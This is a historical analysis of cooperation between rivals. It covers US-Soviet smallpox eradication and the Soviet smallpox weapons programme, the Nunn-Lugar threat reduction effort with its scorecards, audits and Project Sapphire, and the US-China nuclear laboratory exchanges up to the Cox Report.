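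The contribution figures give Smith's view more support. More than 80 percent of Soviet vaccine and about 70 percent of American aid went directly to the receiving countries rather than through the WHO. American staff concentrated on West and Central Africa, while the Soviet Union supplied countries such as Afghanistan, Burma and India. Much of the cooperation therefore consisted of parallel national programmes in different places. The WHO set the vaccine standards, ran the reporting system and paid for things that neither superpower covered, such as petrol for the vehicles the Americans bought in West and Central Africa. The official history ranks the existence of an international organisation as the most important reason for success, but the WHO published that history and was therefore judging its own role.

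**Separate national interests.** The United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on controlling a disease it no longer had, with a vaccine that occasionally caused severe reactions. Even on CSIS's higher figure, eradication cost Washington about two years of that spending. But the same saving was available in 1958, when American officials gave the Soviet proposal no support, so it does not explain why they backed eradication in 1965. Washington's political interests had changed by then, as the malaria programme failed and the Vietnam War made a generous gesture more useful. CSIS also links the effort to détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, but historians usually date détente from the late 1960s, after both governments had committed themselves.

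Manela's evidence is strongest on the freedom experts had in their work. After approving the programme, political leaders in both countries largely lost interest in it. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, moved staff and money to smallpox work in Bangladesh, and his superiors asked few questions. Manela suggests that experts had this freedom partly because vaccination was hard to use as leverage over other governments, unlike the food aid that Johnson tried to use against India. The programme was also cheap, and its staff did not need to share secrets with each other.

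Soviet experts had less freedom than their American counterparts. Soviet authorities investigated Henderson before endorsing him. Ladnyi later insisted on removing a quotation from the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn that the programme's staff had used as a motto in their final report. Henderson called this the only real failure in the collaboration.

American and Soviet scientists had already worked together on polio. The American virologist Albert Sabin had developed a live oral vaccine, but a large trial at home was difficult because American authorities had committed to Jonas Salk's injected vaccine and many Americans had already received it. Sabin gave his virus strains to Soviet colleagues, and in 1959 the virologist Mikhail Chumakov organised trials that reached millions of people in the Soviet Union. The results helped persuade the United States to license Sabin's vaccine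 from 1961. Here too the scientists agreed on the technical question, and each side had something the other lacked.

### Whether rivalry hindered or drove the programme

Rivalry delayed the programme at first. Washington treated the 1958 proposal as a Soviet attempt to take the lead in international health, and Moscow had reason to see the malaria campaign as a way to extend American influence. At two million deaths a year, smallpox killed around 14 million people in the seven years before Johnson's announcement.

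A better-funded campaign would not have saved all of them. In 1959 the forked needle had not been invented, much of the world's vaccine was unreliable, and the WHO was still planning mass vaccination without surveillance. The Soviet Union gave away about 700 million doses between 1961 and 1966, but smallpox was still widespread in some of the countries that received them. More money might have brought the improvements sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

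Rivalry also gave both governments a motive to act. Khrushchev's government wanted a bold proposal to mark its return to the WHO, and Johnson's wanted to repair the damage from Vietnam. American officials who defended health aid at home called disease and poverty the best breeding place for communism. Manela concludes that competition for influence in poorer countries helped produce the collaboration. The records support him for the years after 1965, but before then the same competition had kept the Americans out.

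Rivals can evidently compete by being generous, provided that each can claim some of the credit. The Americans could point to their work in West Africa, and the Soviets to their vaccine and their original proposal for eradication, while the WHO could claim the final success.

### The weapon

The Soviet Union worked on a smallpox weapon during these same years. Manela gives this one sentence and refers readers to, among others, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and claimed in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that the military had a stockpile of several tonnes. He also wrote that Soviet specialists helping with eradication in India had collected the preferred strain there in 1967. His account rests largely on his own word, though President Boris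 Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that an illegal weapons programme had existed. Moscow had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972.

In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report that Zhdanov himself chaired the scientific council that guided its expansion in the 1970s.

Eradication made smallpox more dangerous as a weapon, because governments stopped vaccinating and each year more people grew up without immunity. In Grieco's formula, both countries gained the same safety from disease, but the Soviet Union also gained a military advantage. A suspicious government that knew this might have refused to take part.

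American officials did not know the scale of the Soviet weapons work, so the case can't show whether cooperation would have survived its discovery. Lev Sandakhchiev, a Russian virologist, did recall in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side worried the other might use smallpox research for weapons. The eradication programme continued despite this. The Soviet Union's contribution to eradication was real, whatever its army was doing, but the cooperation gave the United States no protection against the Soviet weapon and almost no warning of it.

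An outbreak in 1971 may have come from that weapons work. Ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. The first patient was a scientist whose research ship had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air. Soviet officials contained the outbreak with quarantine and mass vaccination but did not report it to the WHO, although Soviet experts were helping to run a programme that depended on countries reporting their cases.

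Soviet investigators concluded that she had caught smallpox ashore at a port. In 2002 Alan Zelicoff, an American physician and physicist, argued that a weapons test had infected her on deck. She said she had not gone ashore, and Pyotr Burgasov, formerly the Soviet Union's chief sanitary physician, told a Russian newspaper that a test had caused the outbreak. But the timing also fits infection in port, nobody else on the ship is known to have fallen ill, and no record of the test has been published. A weapons test seems the more likely cause, mainly because a senior Soviet official said so, though he was speaking thirty years later.

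### The two remaining stocks

After eradication, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over, until only two official collections remained. They belonged to the CDC in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow, the two laboratories that had analysed specimens for the campaign. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a Siberian research centre directed by Sandakhchiev that had taken part in the Soviet weapons programme.

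Stored virus had already proved dangerous. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. The World Health Assembly later set a 1999 date for destroying both stocks but has repeatedly postponed the decision.

Those who favour destruction argue that most people are now susceptible to a disease that would kill about a third of those it infected, and that vaccine can be made without the smallpox virus because it uses a related one. Opponents hope that research on the live virus will produce better vaccines or a treatment. Sandakhchiev added that destroying the civilian collections would not answer any remaining questions about secret military work. He was right, since a government that had hidden a weapons programme could also hide a few vials, but he ran one of the two laboratories that stood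 to lose their collections.

Henderson wanted the smallpox stocks destroyed. In a 1998 article he had called the eradication programme a Cold War victory. In *From Russia without love*, a trade press report on the stocks, he blamed the Russians for originally undermining the effort to eradicate the virus.

### What the archives show about motive

The American files show what officials argued and when, but they do not settle why each person acted. Johnson's administration told foreign audiences that fighting disease would rise above the Cold War, and told anti-communists at home that it would help the United States win it. Officials may have believed both arguments, or used whichever suited the listener.

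Historians also disagree about why Candau requested $2.4 million. Manela reads the request as a bargaining move to make the United States pay, and Smith reads it as an attempt to defeat the programme by asking for too much. The vote and the sums are the same in both accounts. Much of the evidence comes from dispatches by American diplomats, who were guessing at what Candau intended.

Accounts differ even on Henderson's appointment. He said he took the job under duress, but Sencer recalled in a 2006 interview that Henderson had wanted it and manoeuvred skilfully to get it.

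To describe Soviet policy, Manela relied mainly on published articles, Assembly records and foreigners' accounts of their Soviet colleagues. The military files on smallpox remain closed. The health ministry may have wanted eradication for its own sake while the army pursued a separate project, or some officials may have seen the campaign partly as a source of dangerous strains, as Alibek's story about India would suggest. Venediktov's remark about checking Henderson's background is known only because Henderson wrote it down, and any surviving Soviet file on Henderson has never been published.

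## Nunn–Lugar threat reduction: budgets, tallies and audits

The United States paid for the three fences around the smallpox buildings at Vector in Siberia from its defence budget, through the Nunn–Lugar programme. GAO, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, published a photograph of the fences in its 2003 report *Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

GAO testified in March 2003 that Congress had authorised more than $6.4 billion to reduce the dangers from former Soviet weapons. Smallpox eradication, by comparison, cost the United States about $25 million over thirteen years. Legislators wanted to know what the threat reduction money was achieving, so officials produced scorecards and auditors checked the results.

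### The coup and the first $400 million

In August 1991 a coup by hardline Soviet officials failed, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. It left more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, about 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Tens of thousands of senior weapons scientists lost full-time work.

In November 1991 Congress passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, which Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, had attached as an amendment to a bill on conventional forces in Europe. The act let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on destroying Soviet weapons, moving and storing them safely beforehand, and setting up safeguards against their spread. Nunn told the Senate that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in its history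 or the greatest proliferation.

The Congressional Research Service describes the early programme as an emergency response to chaos, concerned mainly with who would control the weapons. The risk of terrorism became an argument for it later. In 1996 experts told Congress that terrorists might get nuclear or chemical material from badly guarded Russian plants, and after September 2001 almost every American analyst of the programme justified it by the risk of terrorism.

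### How the money reached Russia

Little of the aid was cash. A typical project went through these steps:

1. Congress voted the funds, and the Pentagon notified it before committing them.
2. The president certified that the recipient country was committed to a list of conditions. Under the U.S. Code (2004) these included forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, not replacing the weapons it destroyed, keeping parts of old warheads out of new ones, and helping Americans verify the work.
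3. An umbrella agreement between the two governments settled the legal questions for all projects at once.
4. Agencies on each side signed an implementing agreement for the particular project, covering the activities, their order and American access to the site.
5. The Pentagon hired contractors, mostly American, who brought in their equipment free of Russian tax and customs duty.
6. American officials checked how the recipients used the equipment.

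In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify Russia because it doubted that Moscow was complying with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. This stalled new projects for months, until Congress allowed a waiver.

The United States and Russia signed the seven-year umbrella agreement in Washington on 17 June 1992. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), in which SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement", barred Russia from suing the United States or its contractors for damage to Russian state property or for the death or injury of Russian personnel. It also made Russia responsible for claims by third parties. If an American contractor's mistake had released rocket fuel into a village, Russia would have had to deal with the villagers' claims. Few companies would have handled missiles and plutonium in Siberia without this protection.

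The agreement also gave American officials the right to examine how Russia used any equipment, training or service it received, on site where possible, and to inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended. Russia got no similar right to visit American weapons sites. This one-way arrangement was reasonable for a donor checking on its aid, but it meant that one nuclear power's officials were inspecting the other's military sites.

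### The official tally

The best-known evidence of success is the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, updated regularly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, published the final edition, dated 31 May 2013, less than three weeks before the umbrella agreement lapsed.

| Item | Held around 1994 | Removed by 31 May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
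|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| ICBM silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 | 906 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
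| Launchers for submarine missiles eliminated | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Ballistic missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The agency calculated its 82 percent success rate on warheads by dividing the number removed by its own target. Divided by the original stock, the rate is 57 percent. A "deactivated" warhead was also not necessarily destroyed. Russia had taken it off its missile and could then dismantle or store it without American monitoring.

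The scorecard combines results from Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, all of which had Soviet missiles on their territory. About 27 percent of the money Congress provided for eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines was spent in the last three. The Congressional Research Service credits promises of American help with persuading them to give up the weapons. That may be the programme's largest achievement, but none of the three was a rival of the United States.

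The aid's effect in Russia is harder to determine. Moscow had already agreed to cut its forces under the START arms control treaty, and many of its missiles were near the end of their service lives, so it would have scrapped some of them anyway. American money probably made that happen sooner and more safely, but nobody knows how many of the 926 ICBMs would have remained in 2013 without it.

### Project Sapphire

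The removal of bomb-grade uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 is easier to judge. In 1992 Kazakh officials surveying what Moscow had left behind found a large store of it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. The plant was in a closed city, and even the local authorities had known little about it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2014) show that the uranium was left over from a Soviet submarine project.

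Andy Weber, an American diplomat, visited the plant in March 1994, and an advance team from the Pentagon went in August to work out transport routes. American law required a public environmental assessment, and the planners feared it would lead to a leak. Jeff Starr, the Pentagon official whose team prepared the operation, said in the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country* that terrorists or hostile governments might try to reach the uranium before the Americans if they heard of the plan. The planners also feared that a plant worker would steal some of the uranium and look for a buyer.

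Three C-5 cargo planes left the United States on 8 and 9 October carrying a team and its equipment. The team had set up inside the plant by 13 October and began repacking the uranium the next day. The uranium was about 90 percent uranium-235 and came as lumps of metal, oxide pellets, fuel rods alloyed with beryllium, machining scraps and contaminated graphite. The team had about 2,200 kilograms of material to pack.

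*Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) recounts that trucks carried the containers away from the plant at three o'clock on a November morning. Planes then flew the cargo to the United States, and it was taken to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* reports that 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were transferred on 21 November. That was enough for roughly 20 bombs, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency's assumption that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

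No thief can now take that uranium from Ulba, however likely a theft was. But Kazakhstan did not want to be a nuclear power and had no secrets to protect at the plant. Russia contributed only by not objecting, and by the Kazakh account it knew about the operation from the start.

### Locks, alarms and ledgers

Russia was not going to hand its own nuclear material to the United States, so the material had to be guarded in Russia. The US Energy Department began this work in 1994 and called it material protection, control and accounting, which means guarding the material, limiting who can reach it and keeping exact records of it. The department aimed to rapidly upgrade all the systems for doing this with modern technology, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Material Protection, Control, and Accounting Program* (1999).

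A theft in 1992 had shown that fences alone would not protect nuclear material. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer with authorized access to a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, a few dozen grams at a time. The institute didn't notice because each theft fell within the losses it allowed for in processing, and the police caught him by chance. Better accounting might have detected the thefts.

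American teams usually improved a site in two phases. They began with quick ways to delay an intruder, such as stronger doors and windows, new locks, fences and movable barriers at the gates. Later they added alarms, sensors and electronic access controls, moved guards closer to the material and helped managers put it in fewer buildings.

The Energy Department identified 105 nuclear sites, with 243 buildings, that needed help. The navy alone had 39 warhead sites and 11 fuel sites, which together held about 4,000 warheads and 60 tonnes of weapons-usable material. For years Russia would not say exactly how many warhead sites needed upgrading or let Americans in to design the work. Agreements in February 2003 gave the Americans limited access, and in 2005 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to speed up the work. By the end of 2008 the two American departments had finished their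 upgrades at most of the warhead sites on the list.

Russia still kept Americans out of many buildings in its nuclear weapons complex. Because security depends on the weakest site, these gaps matter more than the share of finished sites would suggest. Finished upgrades also need maintenance. In 2007 GAO reported progress at Russian sites but called the long-term future of the equipment uncertain, according to a summary by the National Academies. GAO told the Energy Department to change how it measured progress and to track whether Russia could maintain the systems by itself. The existing measure would have kept counting a site as secured even if its alarm broke and nobody repaired it.

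### What the auditors found

The costliest failures involved rocket fuel. In 1995 the Pentagon hired the American company Thiokol to design and build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would turn 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic liquid missile fuel, into industrial solvents. The Pentagon spent about $94 million on the plant, including shipping and support. Early in 2002 Russian officials told the Americans that Russia had used the heptyl for space launches and had none left to process. The plant never opened, and keeping it idle cost $197,000 a month.

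The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in September 2002 that the agency in charge had never obtained a firm commitment from Russia to supply the fuel, or any remedy if Russia did not. According to the National Academies, the inspector general also suggested that Russia put the proceeds from selling the heptyl fuel into the programme. Since the fuel did leave the missile forces, the failure wasted American money but left no weapon in place. It also shows how little the Pentagon could learn about Russian plans from the right to examine American equipment.

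A second project, for disposing of solid rocket motors at Votkinsk, collapsed when the local authorities would not approve it. Together the two failures cost almost $200 million, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). GAO also found that the Pentagon had run its projects more carefully since 2003. Congress added legal safeguards too. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010) requires on-site managers and withholds money until a project has its permits.

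GAO also looked at an Energy Department scheme that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills. In 1999 GAO reported that American weapons laboratories had spent nearly half of the money, and that Russian institutes had received only about a third after Russian taxes and fees. In 2007 it found that the department had inflated the number of weapons scientists it was helping by counting other scientists as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports both findings, along with the department's reply that it had given temporary work to thousands of scientists at around 170 institutes.

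Auditors look for failures, and the programme's own writers had the opposite bias. Joseph Harahan wrote *With Courage and Persistence*, the Pentagon agency's official history, to celebrate the public servants who had made the programme a success. Auditors and official writers rarely disagree about the facts, but they choose different projects to describe.

### The biological sites that stayed closed

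Cooperation went worst on biological weapons. The Soviet programme had employed up to 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. American money reached civilian institutes, including Vector and one at Obolensk, near Moscow, where it paid for a central alarm station. But Russia never gave a full list of the places or people involved, and it kept Americans out of the institutes run by its defence ministry, including those at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg.

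GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) raised a different worry, that Russian scientists might use the aid for offensive research. It reported that the US government planned to place American experts inside the institutes if Russia permitted it. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the Defense, Energy and State Departments replied that "the benefits far outweigh the remaining risks". Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was not persuaded and asked Congress to weigh the unintended consequences.

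Three years later GAO found that the Pentagon had made little progress in securing dangerous pathogens at the 49 sites where the two countries had joint programmes. Russia had refused access to some sites and closed others to the security work. Two-thirds of Russia's chemical weapons stockpile was also still vulnerable to theft, but the two governments were building a plant together at Shchuch'ye to destroy chemical weapons.

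Russia had a motive for treating biology differently from nuclear weapons. Its nuclear weapons were legal and declared, so an American who saw a warhead bunker might learn military details but would not find a treaty violation. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned the Soviet germ programme, and a visitor to a military biological institute might have found proof of a violation or of continuing work. Ordinary military secrecy may also explain the refusals, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

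The other former Soviet republics had less to hide. Russian forces had abandoned sites on their land, and often the new governments had not known about them. American funds helped destroy a large anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and decontaminate Vozrozhdeniya Island, the test site that may have caused the Aralsk smallpox outbreak.

### Did American money pay for Russian missiles?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained early on that the programme had done relatively little and was spending money on projects such as housing for former Soviet officers. Other critics argued that the aid did harm by freeing Russian money for new weapons. If the Pentagon paid to scrap an old submarine that Russia would have scrapped anyway, Moscow could spend the savings on a new missile. Russia began deploying a new ICBM, the Topol-M, in 1997.

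The president's yearly certification was supposed to meet the objection that aid freed Russian money for new weapons, since recipients had to forgo excessive military modernisation. But Russia could call almost any missile a legitimate defence need. Supporters could also point out that Russia received equipment and services instead of cash. That protected the money from theft, but a free yard for cutting up submarines still left the navy with more to spend elsewhere, just as cash would have.

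A better reply is to ask what Russia would have done without the aid. If it would have paid a fraction p of a project's cost, each American dollar freed p dollars for other uses. In the 1990s p was often close to zero. For example, the two governments planned to split the $160 million cost of converting Russia's last three reactors producing plutonium for weapons, which also heated nearby cities. But the estimate more than doubled, and after the 1998 financial crisis Russia could not pay its half. The reactors would probably have kept making plutonium if the United States had not paid for replacement power plants, and even so the last one did not close until 2010.

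Even if p were 1, the sums were modest. Congress appropriated $1.77 billion for eliminating missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia from fiscal year 1993 through 2014, or about $81 million a year. At its low point around 1999, Russia's military budget was worth less than $10 billion at market exchange rates, so the aid could have freed about 1 percent of it. The figure would be higher with the money for guarding warheads and destroying chemical weapons included, but Russia was less likely to have paid for that work itself.

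The objection that American aid replaced Russian spending gained force as Russia grew richer. By 2012 Russia could afford most of the work, so American money largely replaced Russian money. The objection had always applied to officers' housing, which the Russian army had to provide somehow.

### Russia declines to renew

Russian officials had complained about the umbrella agreement for years. According to the Arms Control Association, they said its liability terms would protect Americans who caused damage on purpose, and an American official dismissed this as a Russian "interpretation". The dispute had already ended a programme to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities in 2003. Russia still renewed the umbrella agreement on the old terms in June 2006, one day before it expired.

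In mid-2012 Washington offered another extension with most of the same provisions. In early October Russian officials said they were ready to let the agreement lapse. They objected that Americans could enter Russian military sites while Russians had no similar access in the United States, and they wanted Russia to be a partner instead of a recipient. Some American analysts thought that was reasonable. But the Pentagon's contracting rules required it to check equipment it had paid for, so it could not drop the inspections.

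The governments saved part of the work by signing a protocol on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. The protocol fell under a multilateral agreement that European donors had been using for nuclear clean-up in Russia. Inside Defense reported that Americans would be immune from prosecution unless Russia believed that they had caused an accident "with intent to cause personal injury, loss of life, or damage", in which case the two sides would consult. This partly addressed Russia's complaint about deliberate harm.

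The Russian defence ministry did not take part, which ended American help with missiles, warhead storage and chemical weapons. Work continued with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and with civilian sites to secure nuclear material, check for smuggled material at customs and convert research reactors to safer fuel. Projects that cut into Russia's own arsenal ended first, while those aimed mainly at preventing theft continued, as the argument about relative gains predicts when relations worsen.

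They lasted only eighteen months. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the House of Representatives voted to bar the spending until Russian forces left Ukrainian territory. The final law was milder and allowed work on Russian nuclear material to continue until 2018. This made little difference, because late in 2014 Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help with securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. A year later Congress prohibited new contracts with Russia unless the energy secretary issued a waiver.

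Russia refused to renew the main agreement seventeen months before it annexed Crimea, so the annexation doesn't fully explain why cooperation ended. The end of cooperation also didn't necessarily mean the end of security. Russia said it would guard its own material, and it had the money to do so, but the Americans could no longer see whether it did.

### Accusations about laboratories

The biological projects had by then moved elsewhere. The Pentagon paid for upgrades at 39 laboratories in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It also built secure central laboratories for dangerous pathogens, including one in Tbilisi, Georgia, named after Lugar. Officials had renamed the programme Cooperative Biological Engagement because new partners disliked the word "threat".

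Russia has accused the United States of using these laboratories for biological weapons work. In 2018 its defence ministry alleged that the Tbilisi centre was a cover for such work, and Georgia and the United States denied it. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia made similar claims about Ukrainian laboratories, and Chinese officials repeated them. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to set up an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, three members voted against and ten abstained.

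Nobody has published evidence that any of the laboratories made weapons, and the publicly known projects consist of disease monitoring, training and safer storage. Yet the arrangement was easy to misrepresent, because the laboratories stored dangerous pathogens near Russia's borders and the American defence budget paid for the facilities. The Congressional Research Service had noted in 2015 that a civilian agency could take the lead where a country was uneasy about American security officials. In this case the host governments were content, but Russia, once the programme's main partner, objected.

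### How much of a rivalry was it?

Nunn–Lugar's first decade is a doubtful example of rivals cooperating, because the programme resembled aid with conditions more than a bargain between equals. When Russia signed the umbrella agreement in 1992, it could not pay its own scientists and hoped to join the West. It accepted foreign inspectors, a one-sided liability clause and contracts under American law because it had little choice. Many officials in Washington saw Russia as a former enemy that needed supervision, and William Perry, defense secretary from 1994 to 1997, called the programme "defense by other means".

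But Russia was more than a client even when it was poorest. It kept its biological institutes closed to outsiders, hid the number of its warhead sites, and held an arsenal that could destroy the United States. The years from about 2000 to 2012 are a better test of cooperation between rivals. The two governments fell out over missile defence and the Iraq war, and Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, but American teams still finished their upgrades at Russian warhead sites that year.

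That is evidence that work to prevent theft can continue through a serious quarrel. It is weaker evidence that rivals of equal standing would cooperate this way, because the legal terms dated from 1992 and Russia dropped them once it could afford to. A rival that had never been poor would have been very unlikely to accept them.

### What a tally cannot count

Cutting a missile in half disables it permanently, and inspectors can count the pieces. Better security is harder to measure because the thefts it prevents can't be counted directly. Seizures of smuggled material are a poor measure because they include only what police intercepted. If seizures fall, thieves may have given up or become more careful.

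Suppose that Russia had 100 badly guarded sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major theft in any year (the figures are invented). The chance of ten years without a major theft would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If upgrades made each site ten times safer, the chance would rise to about 90 percent. Such a decade is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with the programme as without it. An observer who began by thinking it equally likely that the upgrades had this effect or none would end the decade about 71 percent sure that they had made the sites ten times safer.

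The programme's managers knew that success was hard to measure. In 2012 the National Academy of Sciences, reviewing the Pentagon's measures at the request of Congress, advised agencies to state a clear objective for each project and explain how it would make Americans safer before they tried to measure success. This advice works well enough for projects such as building a fence, but it is harder to apply to training and to working relationships between laboratories, which the Academy called complex and challenging to measure. Such projects made up a growing share of the work.

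## The US–China nuclear security center: accounts by those who took part

China and the United States built the Center of Excellence near Beijing to train people and test equipment, so its results can't be measured by counting scrapped missiles. The longest account by someone who worked on the center, or on the laboratory exchanges that preceded it, is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997.

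### Exchanges between the weapons laboratories

Lab-to-lab cooperation, meaning direct technical work between the weapons laboratories of two countries, grew out of years of visits. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, toured Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with the coded electronic locks that prevent an unauthorised detonation. Agnew passed on the request, but the Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help.

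In 1990 five more Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Three of them worked with American intelligence analysts, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. According to Yanliang Pan, who is writing a companion history with Hecker, what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's bombs. In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, but the Energy Department turned them down.

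Hecker first went to China in March 1994 because he feared that its weapons complex faced the same dangers as Russia's. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research institute near Beijing, he found security "lax or non-existent". He saw no turmoil like Russia's and blamed the poor security on years of isolation and a lack of expertise.

That July, Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China on arms control and nonproliferation. The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Nancy Prindle, who was managing Sandia's China projects, described the rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Each side paid its own costs, and no American money went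 to China. Officials from six American government bodies supervised the contacts, and Chinese officials oversaw their own scientists.

The Chinese academy hoped for joint work in basic science, such as shock waves and lasers, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Hecker found the American bureaucracy stifling and regretted losing his direct ties with Chinese weapons scientists.

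Chinese institutions set limits too. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining in both countries, which would have helped monitors tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The academy said the study was outside its remit. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might have revealed the power of past explosions.

A workshop in Beijing in August 1997 went better. American scientists explained how they help their government decide which nuclear technology should not be exported, and 18 Chinese weapons scientists traveled 28 hours to attend. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

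### The 1998 demonstration

The largest joint project was a demonstration of material protection, control and accounting at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The partners fitted out a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. China supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software for measurements and records.

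The instruments detect radiation from the material, so staff can check what a container holds without opening it. If someone got past the sensors and took material, the measurements would no longer match the records. Leonid Smirnov's thefts of uranium near Moscow had shown the need for such checks.

Hecker says the demonstration took place during one week in June 1998, although Prindle, writing beforehand, expected it in July. It was meant to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers how separate devices could work as one system. It did not protect any working site, and Prindle listed a trial at such a site as only "under discussion".

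### The Cox Report and its critics

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also began examining security at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles, and some information on six other warheads.

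The committee completed a classified report in January 1999 and released a public version on 25 May. The report's first claim was that China had stolen American design information, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999). The committee said this information covered the neutron bomb and every thermonuclear warhead then in the American ballistic missile force. It judged that the secrets put China's knowledge on a par with America's, and that the laboratories failed to meet even minimal security standards. Among other things, it recommended that the president report to Congress at least every six months on action against Chinese espionage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons-Related Recommendations of the Cox Committee* (1999).

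The affair already had a public suspect by May. On 6 March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying, but the government held him in solitary confinement until he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him, and in September 2000 the newspaper's editors conceded that their coverage had fallen short. Hecker, however, calls Lee's security violations egregious.

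According to the USC US-China Institute, the committee also alleged that the exchanges had been a pipeline for secret information about nuclear weapons. It complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such contacts against the benefits. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had worked with Chinese colleagues since the 1970s, objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee itself had listed alleged losses without weighing them against any gains. Livermore replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that elaborate controls had governed the exchanges from the start.

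The most detailed rebuttal came from Stanford, in *The Cox Committee Report*. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found that the only evidence the committee offered for its sweeping claim about stolen warhead designs was the walk-in informant. They also thought it extremely unlikely that China could turn stolen information into a new generation of warheads without test explosions. They acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified.

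Their argument about testing is weaker than it looks, because China kept testing until July 1996. By then it had held the W-88 information for at least a year, so that information could have influenced the last tests. Hecker cites a 2025 history by the Harvard physicist Hui Zhang, who shows that China used its 1990s tests to develop smaller and lighter warheads.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence on behalf of the CIA director and reported in April 1999. It concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It could not say how much of China's progress came from espionage, publications, conferences, contacts with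 foreign scientists or its own research. It also said that laboratory contacts might help with safety and nonproliferation, and asked for a separate assessment of them.

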